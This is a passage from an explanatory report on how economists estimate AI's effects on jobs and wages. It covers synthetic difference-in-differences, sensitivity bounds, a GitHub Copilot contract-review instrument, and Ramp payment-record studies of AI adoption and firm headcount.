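#### Synthetic difference-in-differences

The first approach weights the comparison occupations so that, together, they move in parallel with the exposed ones before treatment. Here are some invented unemployment rates:

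| | Two years before | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupation | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Comparison A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Comparison B | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Three parts A, one part B | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Unemployment in the exposed occupation falls by 0.7 points, from an average of 4.5% before treatment to 3.8% after it. In the equal mix of A and B, it falls by 1.4 points, from 6.0% to 4.6%. Ordinary difference-in-differences therefore estimates that AI raised unemployment by 0.7 points, but B was recovering from a bad year. With three parts A to one part B, the comparison group stays exactly 1.5 points above the exposed occupation, so the estimated effect is zero. The full method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict what later happened in the comparison group.

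*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) applied the synthetic method to US occupations, with data up to August 2025. Ordinary difference-in-differences showed unemployment rising by 1.2 percentage points more in occupations with above-median exposure, but trends in the two groups clearly differed before ChatGPT's release. With the synthetic method, the increase was 0.2 points. The estimated gain in weekly earnings hardly changed, falling from about $95 to $89 in 2010 prices.

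Synthetic weights can correct for a difference that is visible before treatment, such as the recovery from the pandemic, but not for a new shock that hits only exposed occupations in 2022. The choice of comparison group also matters. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, use the same start date but compare occupations within the same industry, only in sectors such as finance and professional services, and control for remote work. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with 4.9% lower median wages in 2025 and no detectable change in employment. Two studies of the same country with the same start date therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether wages rose or fell.

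#### Sensitivity bounds

The econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed the second approach, which drops the assumption that trends would have been exactly parallel. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have existed between exposed and other occupations without AI. The researcher assumes that this gap moves no faster after treatment than some multiple $\bar{M}$ of its largest movement beforehand:

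$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar{M} \times \max_{s < 0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s|$$

where the periods $s$ are those before treatment. With $\bar{M} = 0$, trends are parallel and the usual estimate stands. As $\bar{M}$ rises, the range of possible effects widens, and the researcher reports the value at which it first includes zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report such bounds, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. The relative position of the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. That fall took about 29 months, a rate of 5.4 points a year. The relative position has since fallen by another 18 points in 43 months, or 5.0 points a year, so the decline has been no faster since ChatGPT's release than before it.

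If $\bar{M}$ is 1 and the earlier annual pace sets the limit, forces other than AI could account for up to 19 points of change since November 2022. The effect of AI could then range from a loss of 37 points to a gain of 1. If $\bar{M}$ is 0.5, the effect would be a loss of between 8 and 28 points. A formal calculation would give wider ranges because it would allow for sampling error and for sharper swings within 2020.

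Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a reasonable argument for a low $\bar{M}$. They attribute the decline before ChatGPT to the end of a pandemic boom. That decline should have stopped once exposed occupations returned to their pre-boom level, but it continued for more than three years. This argument works well against the pandemic boom as an explanation, but less well against remote work, which could have replaced it as the cause in 2022.

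Rambachan and Roth also offer a version that limits how sharply the trend can bend. Its strictest form assumes that the old trend continues in a straight line. A line fitted to the data from mid-2020 to November 2022 predicts the whole later decline, so none of it is attributed to AI, while a line fitted from 2018 to November 2022 is roughly flat, so all 18 points are. The result depends on whether the researcher thinks the pandemic years are a good guide to what would have happened next.

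### If the effect began later

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same age group in the same months of the previous four years. They do not choose a start date for the shock. They focus on 2026 because they argue it might be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for an effect on new graduates to be detectable. Comparing the same months matters because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two points higher in summer than during the rest of the year.

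Unemployment among young graduates did not spike in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

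This doesn't contradict the ADP results. Graduates who cannot find an exposed job may take a different one, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%. The design also tests for a sudden change in 2026, so its estimate would be too small if AI had already raised graduate unemployment in the benchmark years of 2024 and 2025.

A common 2022 date is particularly unhelpful for studying agents, which arrived at least two years later. Suppose AI had no effect on employment in exposed occupations for 30 months after ChatGPT's release, and agents then cut it by 10% for the next 13 months. A single before-and-after coefficient would average the two periods and show a decline of about 3%, which a reader would mistake for a small effect from the start.

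Month-by-month estimates avoid that averaging, and in the ADP data they show no obvious acceleration in the shortfall. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.5 points a month, and then grew by about 0.4 points a month until June 2026. This is evidence against a large, immediate effect of agents on young workers, but weaker evidence against a gradual one, because an effect of agents could have grown just as the effects of interest rates and remote work were fading, so that the total kept growing at about the same rate.

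Researchers could add a second date, such as mid-2025, and estimate how much the gap widened after it. That estimate would still include any delayed effects of chat assistants. It would also rely on exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, who designed them around an early language model, so the scores may miss occupations that only agents can affect. Researchers could learn more by scoring occupations separately for chat assistants and for agents, then checking whether employment fell after mid-2025 in the occupations where the two scores differ most.

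## Firms choose when to adopt: evidence from GitHub contract reviews

To measure the effect of adopting AI, rather than the effect of ChatGPT's release, researchers need to know when each firm adopted it. But firms choose when to adopt for reasons that may also affect hiring, such as an expansion or a plan to cut back. Economists call this selection into adoption. Raymond and Dillon have made the most convincing attempt so far to get around this problem. They use the dates of contract reviews that GitHub had scheduled before it sold an AI assistant to companies.

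### Why better weights do not remove selection

Correcting two-way fixed effects for staggered adoption does nothing about selection. Even a comparison with firms that have no AI measures two things at once. One is the effect on the cohort, $ATT(g,t)$. The other is the gap $B(g,t)$ that would have opened between that cohort and the comparison firms without AI. An estimator that averages these comparisons with weights $w_{g,t}$ gives

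$$\sum_{g,t} w_{g,t}\,ATT(g,t) + \sum_{g,t} w_{g,t}\,B(g,t)$$

Newer estimators use more sensible weights, but the second sum remains. Suppose AI has no effect on hiring, and two cohorts of adopters are coming off a boom. With or without AI, one will cut hiring by 6% more than non-adopters and the other by 4% more. Any positive weights that sum to one then give an estimated effect between −6% and −4%. The biases would cancel only if some weights were positive and others negative, and a researcher would have to know the biases to find those weights.

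Selection doesn't always violate parallel trends. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, 2022) describes a trade-off between assumptions about how units choose treatment and assumptions about how outcomes change over time. For example, if firms buy AI after an unusually good year, parallel trends requires that their results don't tend to fall back afterwards.

### Four estimates from the same firms

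Raymond and Dillon link GitHub's monthly licence records to data from Revelio Labs, which builds employment histories mainly from LinkedIn profiles. They follow 5,414 firms from January 2021 to June 2025. The 3,368 that adopted GitHub Copilot had grown by 10.5% in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4% for the others. Software engineers also made up nearly twice as large a share of the adopters' staff.

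Before turning to contract reviews, they ran the two standard comparisons on these firms. Comparing firms by adoption date gave the contradictory results described earlier, and a comparison around ChatGPT's release widened the contradiction. In log points:

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Around each firm's own adoption date | −5.1 | +1.8 |
| Eventual adopters and other firms, around ChatGPT's release | −10.1 | +6.7 |

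All four estimates are statistically significant, but none is credible, because the adopters' 2021 hiring boom makes the graphs slope before both dates. Controlling for industry and firm size changes the estimates around adoption dates to −2.9 and +2.3 but does not resolve the conflict. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon reported a similar regression that gave −0.2 for hiring, or +1.8 with those controls.

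Selection may also explain why another study of the same product found the opposite of their main result. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* associates adoption with a 3% to 5% higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, mostly at entry level. It compares adopters with non-adopters that look similar in the data, according to an interview with one of the paper's authors, Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. A firm with a new product to build might both buy Copilot and hire programmers, and matching would miss this if the plan was not in the data. The same concern applies to the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found among heavy AI spenders. The two Copilot studies also measure different outcomes, and a firm can hire someone every month while hiring fewer people in total.

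### A date the firm did not choose

All the firms in the sample already used GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI service for storing and managing code. About once a year, each firm and GitHub's sales staff reviewed the firm's contract. These reviews brought together the legal, security and finance teams whose approval a large company needs before it can install new software. A firm that wanted Copilot at another time had to bring those teams together separately. Even before Copilot existed, the share of firms adding ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

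Raymond and Dillon use the contract review schedule from the month before Copilot's business launch in January 2023 to identify each firm's first review after the launch. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans that year. Economists call the review date an instrument because it changes adoption but should affect hiring only through adoption.

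Review dates are not random. GitHub's sales staff earned more commission on larger contracts and pursued the biggest customers early in the calendar year, so firms with early reviews tend to be larger. Otherwise, firms with reviews in the first half of 2023 are similar to the rest. The two groups' shares of software engineers differ by 0.02 standard deviations, while those of adopters and non-adopters differ by 0.42.

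The calculation has three steps. The first stage estimates how much a review raises the probability that a firm has Copilot $\ell$ months later, $\pi_\ell$. The reduced form estimates how much the review changes hiring, $\rho_\ell$, whether or not the firm adopts. The effect of Copilot is then the ratio:

$$\theta_\ell = \frac{\rho_\ell}{\pi_\ell}$$

This is the same division that converts an effect of exposure into an effect of adoption. It gives the average effect among compliers, which here are firms that have Copilot by then only because of the review.

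Staggered review dates can bring back the forbidden comparisons. *Two-way fixed effects instrumental variable regressions in staggered DID-IV designs* (Miyaji 2024) shows that the usual regression uses units already past their instrument date as a benchmark for later ones, which can produce negative weights. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Miyaji 2026) re-estimates the effect of schooling on earnings from British school reforms. The usual regression gives a negative estimate, while a method without forbidden comparisons gives a gain of roughly 20%. Raymond and Dillon avoid the problem with the imputation estimator, which here uses only observations from before a firm's review as the benchmark.

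### What happened to hiring

Reviews raised adoption by 8.6 percentage points after six months and 19.3 points after twelve. Technical hiring began to fall about five months after the review and was 7.6% lower after a year. The quarterly estimates are:

| Quarters after review | Adoption (percentage points) | Technical hiring (log points) | Ratio (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.7 | −2.1 | −36.5 |
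| 2 | +10.7 | −5.0 | −46.7 |
| 3 | +16.1 | −6.3 | −39.1 |
| 4 | +21.5 | −7.3 | −34.0 |

The last ratio gives the headline result, a 29% fall in quarterly technical hiring among compliers ($e^{-0.34} - 1 = -0.29$), with a 95% confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Reviews changed adoption at only about a fifth of firms, so dividing by 0.215 multiplies both the effect of reviews and its sampling error by almost five.

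The monthly data give stronger evidence of an effect. The 7.6% fall is statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the estimates for individual months, only those for months 11 and 12 are significant, and the fourth-quarter figure of −7.3 is not. The monthly ratio implies a 34% fall among compliers. In July, Raymond and Dillon reported a monthly figure of 36%, with an interval from 3% to 65%. There is reasonable evidence that reviews reduced hiring, but the size of Copilot's effect is very uncertain.

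Firms do not appear to have responded by cutting existing staff. Separations were a statistically insignificant 2.9% higher a year after review, and the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower, also insignificant and close to the 2% drop that the hiring shortfall alone would produce. Job postings fell by 14%, significant only at the 10% level, and vacancies took no longer to fill. This suggests that firms hired less because they wanted fewer people, not because they had trouble finding them.

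#### Junior jobs with a lot of coding

Comparing jobs provides stronger evidence. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate, from pre-Copilot LinkedIn job descriptions, how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. The share was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and product design. This score and seniority predicted where hiring fell only when combined. Four quarters after review, junior hiring relative to experienced hiring had fallen by about 20% more in the four most code-intensive roles than in the other four, an estimate nearly four times its standard error.

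This result is harder to explain with a general hiring freeze or a cut to the whole IT budget. It also holds when comparing junior and experienced hires in the same role at the same firm, which removes any shock that changes both by the same proportion.

The ratio implies that hiring of junior software engineers fell by 40% among compliers, with an interval from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. For experienced software engineers, the estimate is a statistically insignificant 15% fall, but the interval runs from a 56% fall to a 64% rise, so this is weak evidence that their hiring was unaffected. Firms also became choosier about experienced hires. External hires into these jobs fell by 13%, and new recruits had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree.

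Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot reduced the code-intensive share of junior technical hires from 72% to 52%. If so, many beginners at these firms now start in jobs such as infrastructure or cybersecurity instead of software engineering. They apply the average adoption response to each group's point estimate and give no interval, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

### Checking the review dates

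Contract reviews could coincide with annual budgeting, when firms also set hiring targets. As a placebo test, Raymond and Dillon moved every review date back a year, to before Copilot's launch, and found no significant effect on hiring. But the test covers only two quarters after the false date, and most of the decline after the real reviews came later than that. In the second quarter, the placebo estimate is −3.3 log points, with a standard error of 2.8, compared with −5.0 for the real reviews. Raymond and Dillon argue that a budget cut made at the review should have shown up within two quarters. Their argument is plausible for a hiring freeze but less so for a smaller recruitment plan that takes effect over the year.

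Accountant hiring is a better check, because a general budget cut should reduce it but Copilot should not. Nearly every firm in the sample employs accountants, and accountant hiring did not fall after reviews. Allowing separate trends by firm size and industry also barely changed the estimated effect on technical hiring, which eases the concern about large firms having earlier reviews.

Raymond and Dillon tested whether firms adopted Copilot in anticipation of a review. Among firms that did not yet have it, about 4% bought it each month, with no rise or dip as the review approached. The rate then jumped in the month of the review. Firms do not seem to have rushed to buy beforehand or to have increasingly held off until the review.

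These tests do not address a concern about the comparison group. The twelve-month mark for a firm reviewed in 2023 falls in 2024, so the benchmark must come from firms that had no review in 2023. Most contracts were reviewed about once a year, so those firms probably had unusual contracts. The check on firms' characteristics splits firms at June 2023 and does not examine this group separately.

### Miyaji's conditions

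Miyaji sets out what researchers must assume for the ratio to equal the average effect on compliers when instrument dates are staggered. Applied to contract reviews, the conditions are:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Reviews raise adoption |
| Monotonicity | No firm adopts later because of its review |
| Exclusion | Reviews affect hiring only through Copilot |
| No anticipation | Firms do not change when they adopt because a review is approaching |
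| Parallel trends in adoption | Without reviews, adoption would have grown equally in firms with early and late review dates |
| Parallel trends in hiring | Without reviews, average hiring would have changed equally in those firms |
| No carryover | Hiring depends on whether a firm has Copilot now, not on how long it has had it |

The parallel trends condition for hiring concerns what would have happened without reviews, whereas the usual condition concerns what would have happened without AI. Many firms would have adopted AI even without a review. At a rate of 4% a month, 39% would do so within a year. If AI affects hiring, the condition also limits how much its effect on these firms can differ between the early and late groups.

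The no-carryover condition is the hardest to accept. If firms need time to reorganise around a tool, its effect after ten months will differ from its effect after one. The ratio is then biased, because a review can bring forward an adoption that would have happened anyway.

Suppose that each month of using Copilot reduces a firm's hiring by another 2%. Out of 100 firms, reviews cause 20 to adopt that would otherwise still be without it after a year. These firms have used it for six months on average, so their hiring is down 12%. Another 10 firms would have adopted in month 8 but, because of the review, adopted in month 2. By month 12 they have used Copilot for ten months instead of four, so the review has reduced their hiring by a further 12 percentage points. Average hiring across all 100 firms falls by

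$$\frac{20 \times 12 + 10 \times 12}{100} = 3.6\%$$

The first stage includes only the 20 firms, because the other 10 have Copilot by month 12 either way. The ratio is therefore 3.6%/0.20, or 18%, although the true effect on compliers is 12%.

The error can also go in the other direction. If firms paused hiring when they adopted and resumed it after six months, the 10 firms would be hiring normally by month 12. Without the review they would still have been in the pause, so the review would seem to have raised their hiring. *Dynamic LATEs with a Static Instrument* (Ferman and Tecchio, 2023) proves a general version of this for a single lottery that offers people a treatment they cannot undo, such as training. Estimates for each period mix the effects of different lengths of exposure, possibly with negative weights.

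The quarterly ratios are somewhat reassuring because they stay between −34 and −47 log points, whereas they should grow if the effect grew steadily with use. But their intervals are so wide that Raymond and Dillon say they cannot distinguish an immediate, constant effect from one that builds up. They say that separating the two would require additional instruments.

*Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure* (2025), which studies medical procedures that restore blood flow, drops the assumption of no carryover. It lets the effect grow with time since treatment, but assumes that each additional period of exposure has the same average effect whenever it occurs. This is reasonable for an operation that stays the same but less so for Copilot, because a firm's seventh month of use might involve autocomplete alone or autocomplete with a chat assistant, depending on the date.

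The estimated effect of the reviews themselves, a 7.6% fall in hiring, does not depend on the no-carryover condition. It is therefore more trustworthy than the 29% or 34% fall attributed to Copilot, but less useful for learning what adoption does.

### How far the results extend

The average firm in the sample is 47 years old and has more than 8,000 employees. The ratio may not apply to start-ups, which can install an AI tool without going through procurement and may respond to cheaper software by building more of it. Even among large firms, the ratio describes only those that needed a review to prompt adoption, not those that bought Copilot as soon as they could.

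The study is evidence about autocomplete and chat, from a period when Copilot had little competition among large companies. The estimates follow firms for a year after reviews in 2023, so they end in December 2024, before Copilot added its first agent. The full dataset ends in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor launched enterprise versions of their coding tools in August and October of that year.

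Technical hiring across the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm each quarter. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of that decline to Copilot if they count only the effect of reviews, 19% if they count only compliers, and 51% if every adopter responded as compliers did. They conclude that other economic forces explain at least half of the decline. That conclusion is too strong, because they acknowledge that firms that adopted without a prompt might have cut hiring by more than compliers did. These figures do not measure jobs lost in the whole economy, because people these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere.

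Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Raymond, who is at MIT, acknowledges a Microsoft fellowship. Their ties to Microsoft gave them access to licence and contract records that outside researchers would struggle to obtain, so the results are harder to replicate.

### Reusing the design for agents

Raymond and Dillon argue that other researchers can use procurement cycles to study each new wave of AI, because suppliers routinely sell new products, upgrades and larger token budgets at scheduled reviews. Research on agents would benefit from this design. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compare 718 firms by when they adopted coding assistants and agents. They find that both raise productivity, but that the gains do not fully carry through to software output or employment, partly because agents create more work for the people who review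 code. Those firms chose when to adopt, so selection could affect the employment result.

Reviews may have less influence over when people start using agents. *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (Kapani, 2026) reports 78% adoption of Claude Code but only 50% daily use, and cites an engineering leader who blames procurement and says engineers go around it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during a rollout of Claude Code and a Copilot agent, and found that first use spread mainly through social networks. Neither source shows that reviews no longer affect what companies buy. Researchers can check whether reviews still affect adoption by re-estimating the first stage for each product, ideally with data on use as well as licences.

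The design cannot measure the effect of upgrades that reach every subscriber at once. It would work better for products that firms must buy separately, or for larger usage budgets. Miyaji extends the method to treatments with several ordered levels, such as low, medium and high use. The extended method estimates a weighted average effect of moving up one level.

Repeated reviews also make it hard to separate the effects of successive products. A firm with a review every January gets each year's new product about nine months before a firm with a review every October, so when agents arrive, the January firm will also have had more time with chat. Comparing the two firms would therefore mix the effect of earlier access to agents with any lasting effect of earlier access to chat. Jaeger and colleagues describe a similar problem in comparisons of cities that received successive waves of immigration.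 To separate the effects, researchers would need firms whose review dates changed between products for reasons unrelated to AI. That may be hard to establish, since buying the earlier product could itself have changed the contract. To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon use only the first review after Copilot's launch.

Annual reviews also limit how long researchers can follow the effects, because after a year few firms have not had a review. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the hiring shortfall they found would need to last about two years to reduce technical headcount by roughly 3.5%, enough for them to detect.

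## What records of AI spending show

Payment records show when each firm began paying for AI products and how much it paid. They cover many products at thousands of smaller firms, while GitHub's contract records cover one product at large firms. Most of the published evidence from payment records comes from the payments company Ramp. Unlike scheduled contract reviews, these records don't give researchers an outside reason for the timing of a purchase.

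### What a payment shows

Each record gives a date, a supplier and an amount, and often the receipt line naming the product. These details let Kharazian and colleagues pick out spending on chatbots, coding agents, rented AI chips and metered access to models. The records cover bank transfers as well as card payments. Transfers make up 66% of all spending in the Ramp data that Stevens (2026) used in *Payrolls to Prompts*.

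The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that Ramp's figures miss free tools and AI features built into other software. They also miss anything a firm buys outside Ramp. Conversely, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that a firm can pay for subscriptions its staff rarely use.

Spending records also misdate the adoption of AI built into other software. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026), many software companies first added AI features at no extra charge and began billing for them later. The share of established software suppliers that bill for such a feature rose from 8% to 14% in a year. A customer that has used one since 2024 but first paid in 2026 looks like a 2026 adopter, and any change in its headcount between those dates would look like a trend that preceded AI.

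The amount a firm spends on AI is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how the firm is billed. Under seat billing, ten subscriptions at $25 cost $250 a month whether staff use them all day or never. Under usage billing, the cost rises with the number of tokens. Usage-billed products grew from 24% to 36% of spending on AI inside other software in a year, and the median firm with usage billing spends 10.6 times as much on these features as the median firm that pays only for seats. Some of that gap must reflect heavier use, but a firm that switches between the two kinds of billing can appear to use AI more or less heavily without any change in how its staff work.

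Prices change quickly as well. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the average price of a million tokens at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 in September. At those prices, a firm that spent the same amount on tokens in both months would have used 69% more in September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a further 21% fall in one month that autumn. Some of the decline probably came from firms choosing cheaper models, so token counts are not a consistent measure of AI use either.

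Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for autonomous agents in these data by measuring how much AI use falls on Sundays. If AI ran at the same rate every day, Sundays would account for 14.3% of a week's tokens. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The low Sunday share is reasonable evidence against large numbers of agents running unattended around the clock. It is weak evidence about agents in general, because an agent that a programmer launches on a Tuesday produces its tokens on a Tuesday. The finding is therefore compatible with the large agentic share of tokens that Borri and colleagues measured on OpenRouter.

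### Why adoption rates range from 18% to 78%

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ by a factor of four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to a representative sample of US businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), compares the Census results with a survey of workers and with the Atlanta Fed's survey of US executives.

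| Source | Period | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Employment at those firms | 32% |
| Survey of workers | Nov 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Ramp | July 2026 | Ramp customers paying for AI that month | 55.7% |
| Executives in four countries | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Firms using AI | 69% |
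| US executives, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | Employment at firms using AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the largest cause of the differences is probably whom each survey samples and whether it counts firms or workers. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and 99 firms with 10 employees each do not, 1% of firms use AI, but about half of all employees work at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and 56% of employment, and they are the most likely to use AI.

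But weighting the Census survey by employment raises its estimate of AI use only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the 60-point gap with the estimate from US executives. Firm size doesn't explain the rest either. In the Census survey, only 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI as late as October 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

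Question wording probably matters a great deal. Until November 2025, the Census survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". Allen calculates that the reported rate was 159% higher in manufacturing and 47% higher in professional services in the new series than in the old one. The Census question also covers only the previous two weeks, and respondents used to the older, narrower question may still not count occasional use.

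The surveys also differ in who answers them. About a tenth of respondents to the Census survey say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives should know more, but Allen suggests they may feel pressure to present their firms as AI users. Their answers can also include very light use. Executives in the four-country survey themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

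Ramp's rate is higher than the Census rate partly because its customers are not typical businesses. Ramp also counts a firm as an adopter if it made any payment for AI that month. Ramp does not count firms that use only free tools, while the Census survey does if the respondent mentions that use. A company can therefore be an adopter in one dataset and part of the comparison group in the other.

### Headcount at 21,559 firms

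Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio Labs' monthly estimates of headcount. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026 and include a firm only in months when it spends at least $5,000 through Ramp and has at least five employees. The researchers counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had three months of AI spending at $100 or more, and 5,633 of the 21,559 firms met this rule. The rule could miss a firm that pays $1,200 for AI once a year, unless researchers spread the payment over twelve months.

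The study ranks adopters by their early AI spending per employee, using headcount from the month before adoption. The top third are "high" spenders and the rest are "low" spenders. High spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month, about the price of one chatbot subscription, and low spenders paid $2.78.

Kharazian and colleagues then used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator separately for the two groups. They compared high spenders with firms that would later become high spenders but had not yet adopted, and did the same for low spenders, adjusting for sector. The results, averaged over the first 24 months after adoption, are:

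| Outcome | Low spenders | High spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Total headcount | −0.6% | +10.2% |
| Entry-level headcount | −1.7% | +12.0% |
| Engineering headcount | −0.4% | +7.3% |
| Customer service headcount | −2.0% | +6.3% |

All the estimates for high spenders are statistically significant, and none are for low spenders. By sector, the gain is significant only in information, which includes software and media companies. High spenders in that sector grew by 13.4%.

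#### The case for comparing adopters with later adopters

Firms that never adopted AI are a poor benchmark. Their median headcount growth was 1.6% a year, compared with 6.0% for adopters in the year before they adopted. Adopters were also more likely to have venture capital backing (34% against 9.5%). When Kharazian and colleagues used never-adopters for comparison, the estimated gains rose to 6.5% for low spenders and 12.6% for high spenders. But the two groups were already diverging before adoption. The estimates differed significantly from zero in all 11 pre-adoption months checked for low spenders, and in 8 of 11 for high spenders.

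Later adopters are more alike. In the year before adoption, average headcount at adopters as a whole closely tracked headcount at firms that had not yet adopted. Firms within the same spending group should also be more similar. Firms are ranked using early spending and headcount before adoption, so later hiring cannot change a firm's group. Kharazian and colleagues report that this ranking was a good predictor of spending two years later and of the use of more advanced products such as coding agents.

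This is a sensible choice between the two comparison groups, but 3 of the 11 pre-adoption checks still fail for high spenders, when only about one in twenty would fail by chance. None fails for low spenders or for high spenders in the information sector. The information-sector result is the best evidence in the study's favour, although its standard error is more than twice as large, so a pre-adoption difference would be harder to detect.

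#### What the 10.2% averages

In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian describes the result as headcount growth of 10% "over the two years following adoption". That could be mistaken for the gain after two years. It is actually an average over all the months after adoption, including the first few, when almost nothing had happened. The month-by-month estimates for high spenders are much larger by the end:

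| Months after adoption | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in headcount | +0.3% | +2.0% | +7.4% | +21% | +32% | +57% |

An average that gave every month equal weight would be roughly 20%. The reported average is lower because every cohort contributes to the early months and few contribute to the late ones. On average, high spenders have only 13 months of data after adoption.

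The 57% estimate comes from a small group of early adopters. The data end in February 2026 and a firm needs three months of spending to enter a group, so the last firms in the study adopted in December 2025. By then every high spender in the study had adopted, leaving none for comparison after November 2025. The month-24 estimate can therefore come only from firms that adopted by November 2023. Those that adopted in that month can be compared at month 24 only with high spenders that adopted in December 2025.

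Kharazian and colleagues interpret the rising path as a learning curve, in which firms take 6 to 12 months to work out how to use AI and then expand. That is possible, but a difference in growth unrelated to AI would also accumulate over time.

#### Small firms with plans to grow

High spenders averaged 26.7 employees before adoption, while low spenders averaged 193.4, so a 10.2% gain for the average high spender is about three jobs. The adoption rule makes small firms more likely to count as high spenders, because a firm with five employees that spends the minimum of $100 a month already spends $20 per employee. A firm with 193 employees would have to spend about $3,900 a month to match that.

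The estimates count each firm once, so they are also a poor guide to the effect on the average employee. The low spenders had about 768,000 employees in total and the high spenders about 44,000. Applying the estimates to those totals gives a gain of about 4,500 jobs at high spenders and a loss of about 4,600 at low spenders. The loss could easily be zero, since the confidence interval for low spenders runs from a fall of nearly 4% to a rise of about 2.5%. But because the estimated gain and loss roughly cancel, the study is weak evidence that adoption raised total employment even at these firms.

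High spenders also grow a great deal relative to what they spend on AI, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues is a reason to doubt that AI caused the growth. At the averages above, a high spender initially pays about $11,000 a year for AI and adds 2.7 employees. At these firms' average salary of about $126,000, those employees would cost over $340,000 a year. The simpler explanation is that firms with money to expand buy both software and labour, although AI spending usually rises after the first months and a cheap tool can sometimes make a business much more profitable.

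The intensity measure makes this problem worse. Suppose a start-up with 10 employees has just raised money and plans to double in size. It buys 20 AI subscriptions at $25 each, to cover the new staff too. Its spending is $50 per current employee, twice what it would be without the hiring plan, so it is more likely to count as a high spender. When the new employees arrive, their jobs look like an effect of AI.

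The comparison group has a less obvious flaw. For a firm that adopts in 2025, the researchers measure headcount in 2025, after two years in which it may have grown. A firm that grew quickly has more employees to divide its spending by, so it is less likely to count as a high spender. Here is an invented example in which AI has no effect, every firm spends $300 a month and high spenders are those that spend at least $20 per employee:

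| Firm | Adopts | Employees, 2023 | Employees, 2025 | Spending per employee at adoption | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 20 | $30 | High |
| B | 2023 | 10 | 10 | $30 | High |
| C | 2025 | 10 | 20 | $15 | Low |
| D | 2025 | 10 | 10 | $30 | High |

Just before C and D adopt, the early high spenders, A and B, have gained an average of 5 jobs. The only comparison firm in their group, D, has gained none, so AI seems to have raised headcount by 50%. C has grown as much as A, but that growth moved it into the low-spending group. Pre-adoption checks might not reveal the problem, because A and B, like D, stayed small until they adopted.

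This bias would disappear if firms raised their AI spending in proportion to headcount, but they probably do not. In Ramp's summer report, median monthly spending was $22.79 per employee in firms with fewer than 25 employees and $3.39 in firms with 100 or more. The same sorting would make the estimate for low spenders too low. Kharazian and colleagues could test for it by pooling all adopters, or by dividing spending by each firm's headcount on the same early date. Their tables report only separate estimates for the two groups.

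Firms that shrink enough can also drop out of the data, because the study includes only months with at least $5,000 of Ramp spending. If some high spenders failed after adopting, the later estimates would mostly reflect the survivors.

#### How much weight the result deserves

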